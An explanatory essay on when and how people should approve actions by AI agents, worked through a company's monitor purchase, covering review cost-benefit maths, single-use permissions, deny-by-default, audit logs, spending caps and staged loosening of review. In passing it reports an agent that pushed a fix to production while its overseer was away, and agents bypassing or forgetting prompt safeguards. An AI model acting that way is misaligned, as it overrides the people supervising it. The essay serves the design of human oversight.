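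A purchase can have more than one commit point. If the company asks for approval only when it pays the invoice, it may already owe £200,000 under the contract. The clerk needs to see the order before it is placed, and software can then check that the payment matches it. The confidential quotes from rival suppliers need protection earlier, before their text is sent to the provider's servers.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which is guidance and not law, suggests human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour (such as a delivery route twice as long as the median) and anything the user has chosen to review. It counts making payments and "sending communications" as irreversible. Read literally, the latter covers every email, so a company deciding which actions need approval also has to consider how much it could lose from each one.

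Dayos, a software company featured in the framework, sorted its internal IT requests this way. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, now go through without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. Staff handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes, without the agent. The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rates, so it is weak evidence that these are the right proportions.

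### When is a review worth its cost?

Let p be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, d the chance that the reviewer notices, and L the loss that the company could not undo afterwards. Let c be the cost of the review, including the delay and any good orders that the reviewer wrongly stops. On average a review prevents a loss of p × d × L, so it is worth doing when:

p × d × L > c

American negligence law has a formula of the same kind. In *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, so nobody noticed the leak in time. Under Judge Learned Hand's test, a person is careless if they skip a precaution whose burden is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. Hand decided that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours, and the owner had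 to bear part of the loss.

The approval test includes d because an attendant who sleeps through the leak doesn't prevent any harm. A company that does this calculation itself may get a different answer than a court would, because it might count only its own losses. A court applying negligence law would also count foreseeable harm to anyone to whom the company owes a duty of care. An agent that handles customers' addresses therefore probably deserves more review than the company's own losses would justify.

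Judges seldom have figures for these factors, and elsewhere they usually weigh them without a formula. Blycha and colleagues, who cite mainly Australian and English law on this point, weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm an agent could do "acting at scale without human review". They conclude that a responsible director could not authorise an agent without limits on its authority and a way for the company to revoke it. This is a good argument for those measures, but it doesn't establish that a person should approve each action.

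When d is low, a company that skipped a review can argue that the omission probably did not cause the loss, because the review would rarely have caught such an error. But the company would then struggle to present its other approvals as evidence of care.

#### The monitor order in numbers

Suppose one order in 1,000 contains a serious error, such as an extra zero. The company could resell the 900 surplus monitors for 70% of their price, so it would lose £54,000 of the £180,000. A careful ten-minute review costs £10, including the delay.

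If the clerk notices 60% of such errors, a review saves an average of 0.001 × 0.6 × £54,000, or about £32, well above its £10 cost. If the clerk notices only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the review saves about £7, which is less than it costs. If the monitors carried the company's logo and nobody else wanted them, L would be the full £180,000, and even a clerk who notices 13.6% of errors would save about £24 per order.

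On the same assumptions, with an attentive clerk, review saves more than it costs on proposed orders above about £62,000. If one order in 100 were wrong, that break-even point would be about £6,200. The company's £10,000 threshold could therefore be far too low or slightly too high, depending on how often its agent makes mistakes.

Sending the clerk more orders also reduces d. A larger company might place 300 orders a day. A mistake in one of the ten largest would cost it £54,000, and a mistake in any of the others £500. These costs are made up, but the table uses the 60% that Yan's participants caught and the 5% that Anthropic's testers caught after 50 or more requests.

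| | The clerk reviews all 300 | The clerk reviews the ten largest |
|---|---|---|
| Time per order | About 90 seconds | Ten minutes |
| Chance of noticing an error | 5% | 60% |
| Average loss prevented per day | £34 | £324 |
| Cost per day | £300 | £100 |

Reviewing everything costs three times as much and prevents about a tenth of the loss. The real difference might be smaller, since the two detection rates come from different tasks. But each extra request takes attention from the others, and a company that counts only the clerk's minutes will miss this effect.

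The company can estimate L and c fairly well, and it can get some idea of p from its log of blocked orders. It will know very little about d unless it plants errors and counts how many the clerk catches.

### What should a yes cover?

The clerk should approve one exact action: buying 100 monitors of this model from this supplier, at £180 each, on these terms. The approval should include an expiry time and any conditions, such as a minimum balance left in the account. If any of these details changes, the clerk has not approved the new version.

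Wu and colleagues propose a way for software to enforce this:

1. The agent fills in every detail that matters, such as the amount, the recipient and the maximum fee. Software computes a digital fingerprint of the result, which changes if any of those details changes.
2. A rule checker compares the action with the user's instruction, two sets of rules and the evidence they require. A person's approval can be one item of evidence. Missing, expired or conflicting evidence counts as a no.
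3. If the action passes, the system issues a permission that works once, for that fingerprint only, within a fixed period.
4. Just before execution, the system repeats the checks and confirms that nobody has used or revoked the permission. It then uses up the permission and carries out the action as one indivisible step, so that nothing can change in between.

In one example, a finance department allows a transfer of up to 10,000 units of a digital dollar to a recipient called Alice. The agent proposes 7,500, and the system issues a permission for exactly that transfer. If someone changes the recipient to Bob, the permission fails. In each of 100 trials, 32 requests used the same permission at once, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, a cancellation was issued at about the same time as the payment, and no payment went through after a cancellation.

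The authors work for a security company and tested their own prototype, which handles one type of payment and moves no real money. They don't claim it proves that the evidence is true or that the instruction matches what the user wanted. The design also fails if the agent has another way to pay, such as a saved card number.

In variant (e), the clerk approves 100 monitors at £180 and the price rises to £195 before dispatch. The new price changes the fingerprint, so the permission fails and the order goes back to the clerk. That is the right result if the clerk cared about the price. But if prices change every hour, the clerk will get the same order repeatedly and will probably stop reading it.

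The company could reduce this problem by having the clerk approve a ceiling of £200 each and £20,000 in total for 100 monitors of this model from this supplier, valid until 5 p.m. on Friday. Software would then check the exact order against that ceiling. The price of £195 would pass without another request, but a price of £205 would need one. In Wu and colleagues' basic version, each permission covers one exact action, so the ceiling would have to go in the instruction that the software checks.

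The software should treat every condition as compulsory. Suppose it gives an order 25 points each for a known supplier, a normal price, the right address and a plausible quantity, and sends any order that scores at least 70. The order for 1,000 monitors fails only on quantity, so it scores 75 and goes out. Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, proves that such scoring systems cannot guarantee that any single condition is met. The proof is simple and comes with no data, but a company that adds up risk signals can easily make this mistake.

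#### What the clerk sees

IMDA recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear and avoid long logs. Tencent's coding agent, another case study in the framework, explains complicated commands in plain language, for example that a command will back up a database without changing it. This helps people who can't read the command, but the explanation may be wrong. The clerk's screen should therefore show the quantity, price and total taken directly from the order, next to the original instruction.

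For high-risk actions, the framework suggests asking the person for a written reason before they approve or reject the action. Asking for a reason in both cases keeps rejection from being more work than approval.

### When nobody answers

If the clerk is ill or asleep, the order should wait. IMDA recommends that software deny actions by default when human supervisors are unreachable, or when an agent tries something the company has no approval policy for. One reason is that waiting usually does little harm compared with a mistake the company cannot undo. Another is that an agent may treat a missing answer as a problem to solve, like the coding agent that pushed its fix into production while the head of engineering was off work.

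The company can enforce the wait for approval by keeping the ordering password in separate software, which releases an order only after it receives the approval. Telling the agent to wait is not enough, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a safeguard in its prompt, as IMDA warns in a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant.

Each request should also have a deadline and a deputy who can answer it. If the deadline passes, the request lapses, and a clerk who returns on Monday gets a new request with current prices. The software should report the lapse to the agent as a normal result, because an error message might prompt the agent to try again. Lavi similarly treats deferring, escalating and asking for more information as valid outcomes.

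Waiting for approval is sometimes riskier than acting. If the order for 1,000 monitors has already gone out, a message revoking it loses its value within minutes. The company could let the agent send that message without approval, because ordering again is usually easier than getting out of a contract.

### What to record

A useful record covers the proposal, the decision and the effect, joined by a reference number or fingerprint:

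- **The proposal.** The user's instruction, the exact order, the quotes the agent relied on, and the version of the rules that applied.
- **The decision.** Who or what decided, when the request appeared, when the answer came, any conditions, and a copy of the screen.
- **The effect.** What the software actually sent, when it left, what the supplier's system replied, and any later change or cancellation.

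Wu and colleagues point out that a record of a positive decision does not establish that the system issued a permission, used it, or achieved the expected result. Many logs would merge these steps into one line reading "approved, success". The copy of the screen is meant to protect the clerk.

The record should also identify the person the agent was working for. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a scientific computing system in which every job an agent submits carries the user's own identity. A purchasing company whose agents all share one account would have trouble working out whose instruction led to an order.

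IMDA recommends keeping records of failures that nobody can delete, and tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how long they take to respond. A low rejection rate proves little by itself, so the company should also record how often reviewers catch the errors it plants to test them.

### Alternatives to approving every action

#### Hard limits

Stockbrokers faced a version of this problem before AI agents existed, because some let customers' software send orders straight to an exchange, faster than anyone could read them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) responded in 2010 with rule 15c3-5, published in the Federal Register as *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*. The rule requires brokers with market access to have controls reasonably designed to stop orders above a preset credit or capital threshold before they reach the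 market. SEC staff say the rule is meant to protect other traders and the financial system as well as the broker.

In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes after faulty software sent millions of unwanted orders. The SEC found that the firm's systems had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, and nobody had acted on them. A limit on the firm's total exposure would not have depended on staff reading emails. Knight paid $12 million in the first case under the SEC's market access rule.

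Hard limits have their own weaknesses. *Market Access Rule*, from the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, FINRA, lists failures at firms FINRA supervises. Some set thresholds that were unreasonable for their business. Some let staff change limits during the day without approval or a written reason, or did not make sure that temporary changes ended. Others relied on separate controls without considering them together.

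The purchasing company could make the same mistakes. A cap of £20,000 per order takes little effort to add and stops the order for 1,000 monitors, but the agent could still place ten orders for 100 each, so the company also needs a daily cap. Spending caps won't catch an order for 100 monitors of the wrong model. The company should also require a second person to approve any change to the limits, a check that might have caught the misplaced allow rule too.

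In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) describe a design in which software blocks forbidden actions, lets low-risk ones through and sends the rest to a person for approval. They sort actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do, and warn that too many categories become hard to maintain.

#### Delay

The company could hold every order for two hours, then send it unless someone objects. During those two hours the order is still a proposed action, so anyone at the company can cancel it without the supplier's consent. This suits smaller orders that the clerk would nearly always approve, though the price may change or the stock may run out in the meantime. The delay prevents a mistake only if a person or a program checks the held orders.

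#### A right to cancel

IMDA's working group suggested a contractual right to cancel within a week of purchase for companies that review purchases weekly. This postpones the commit point until after the order has gone out and spares the clerk urgent requests. But the supplier cannot count on the sale for a week and may charge for that. Even 1% extra would add £200 to a £20,000 order, far more than the cost of the clerk's ten-minute review. The supplier might agree at no extra charge for standard goods that are easy to resell.

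The right to cancel a purchase should last longer than the gap between reviews. If staff review purchases every Friday afternoon, an order placed just afterwards will be a week old when they see it, so the right to cancel might last ten days. The company should also avoid paying before that period ends, so that it doesn't have to get its money back if it cancels.

The working group worried that a business with more bargaining power might insist on a right to rescind any contract its agent made. A small supplier could then bear most of the risk of a large customer's faulty software. Without that contractual right, a business customer gets little help from the statutory rules on correcting orders.

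#### Review that loosens in stages

Review can also start strict and loosen as evidence builds up. Suppose a clinic lets an AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they take effect for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

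This arrangement is sensible if the early reviews are good. Even if the physician finds no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could be as high as 3%. After 500 cases without errors, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physician notices every error. A company copying this arrangement should measure d before it relaxes anything.

Review after the fact also prevents less harm, because the patient may already be using the cream. That risk is easier to accept for a mild skin treatment than for a drug that could cause lasting injury within a day.

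The Singapore framework supports a gradual rollout too. Singapore's government technology agency first gave coding agents to its own staff, for use only on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It later let users run some commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without constant approval requests.

The framework also recommends a new review after a major change, such as a model update. A good record with the old model is weaker evidence about the new one, so the company should go back to an earlier stage.

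### The case against asking people

Critics of approval steps have a strong argument. People miss most bad proposals when they see too many, the clerk may get the blame, and approval slows the agent down. IMDA itself accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow "becomes impractical at scale". The company might do better to spend the money on automatic checks instead.

The monitor example supports this. If an automatic check catches 89% of serious errors, as Anthropic's did with dangerous commands, the chance that a remaining order is wrong falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,000. Even a clerk who notices 60% of errors then saves less than £4 per order, while the review costs £10. If the company cannot resell the monitors, the review saves about £12, slightly more than it costs.

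But a check that works on coding commands may be much worse at catching a mistaken purchase. The clerk might know that the company cancelled its new office last week, which software can't detect if nobody has recorded it. The errors that a good automatic check misses may be the ones that take such knowledge to catch, or they may be just as hard for a person to spot. The company can find out which by testing the clerk on them.

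The law sometimes limits this choice too. A lender that removes the person from its credit decisions may need one of the exceptions in article 22 of the GDPR, however good its software is. No such rule applies to ordinary purchases, and the company can drop most approvals. It should still require the clerk's approval for large orders that it could not cancel or resell, and let the clerk call whoever asked for the monitors.
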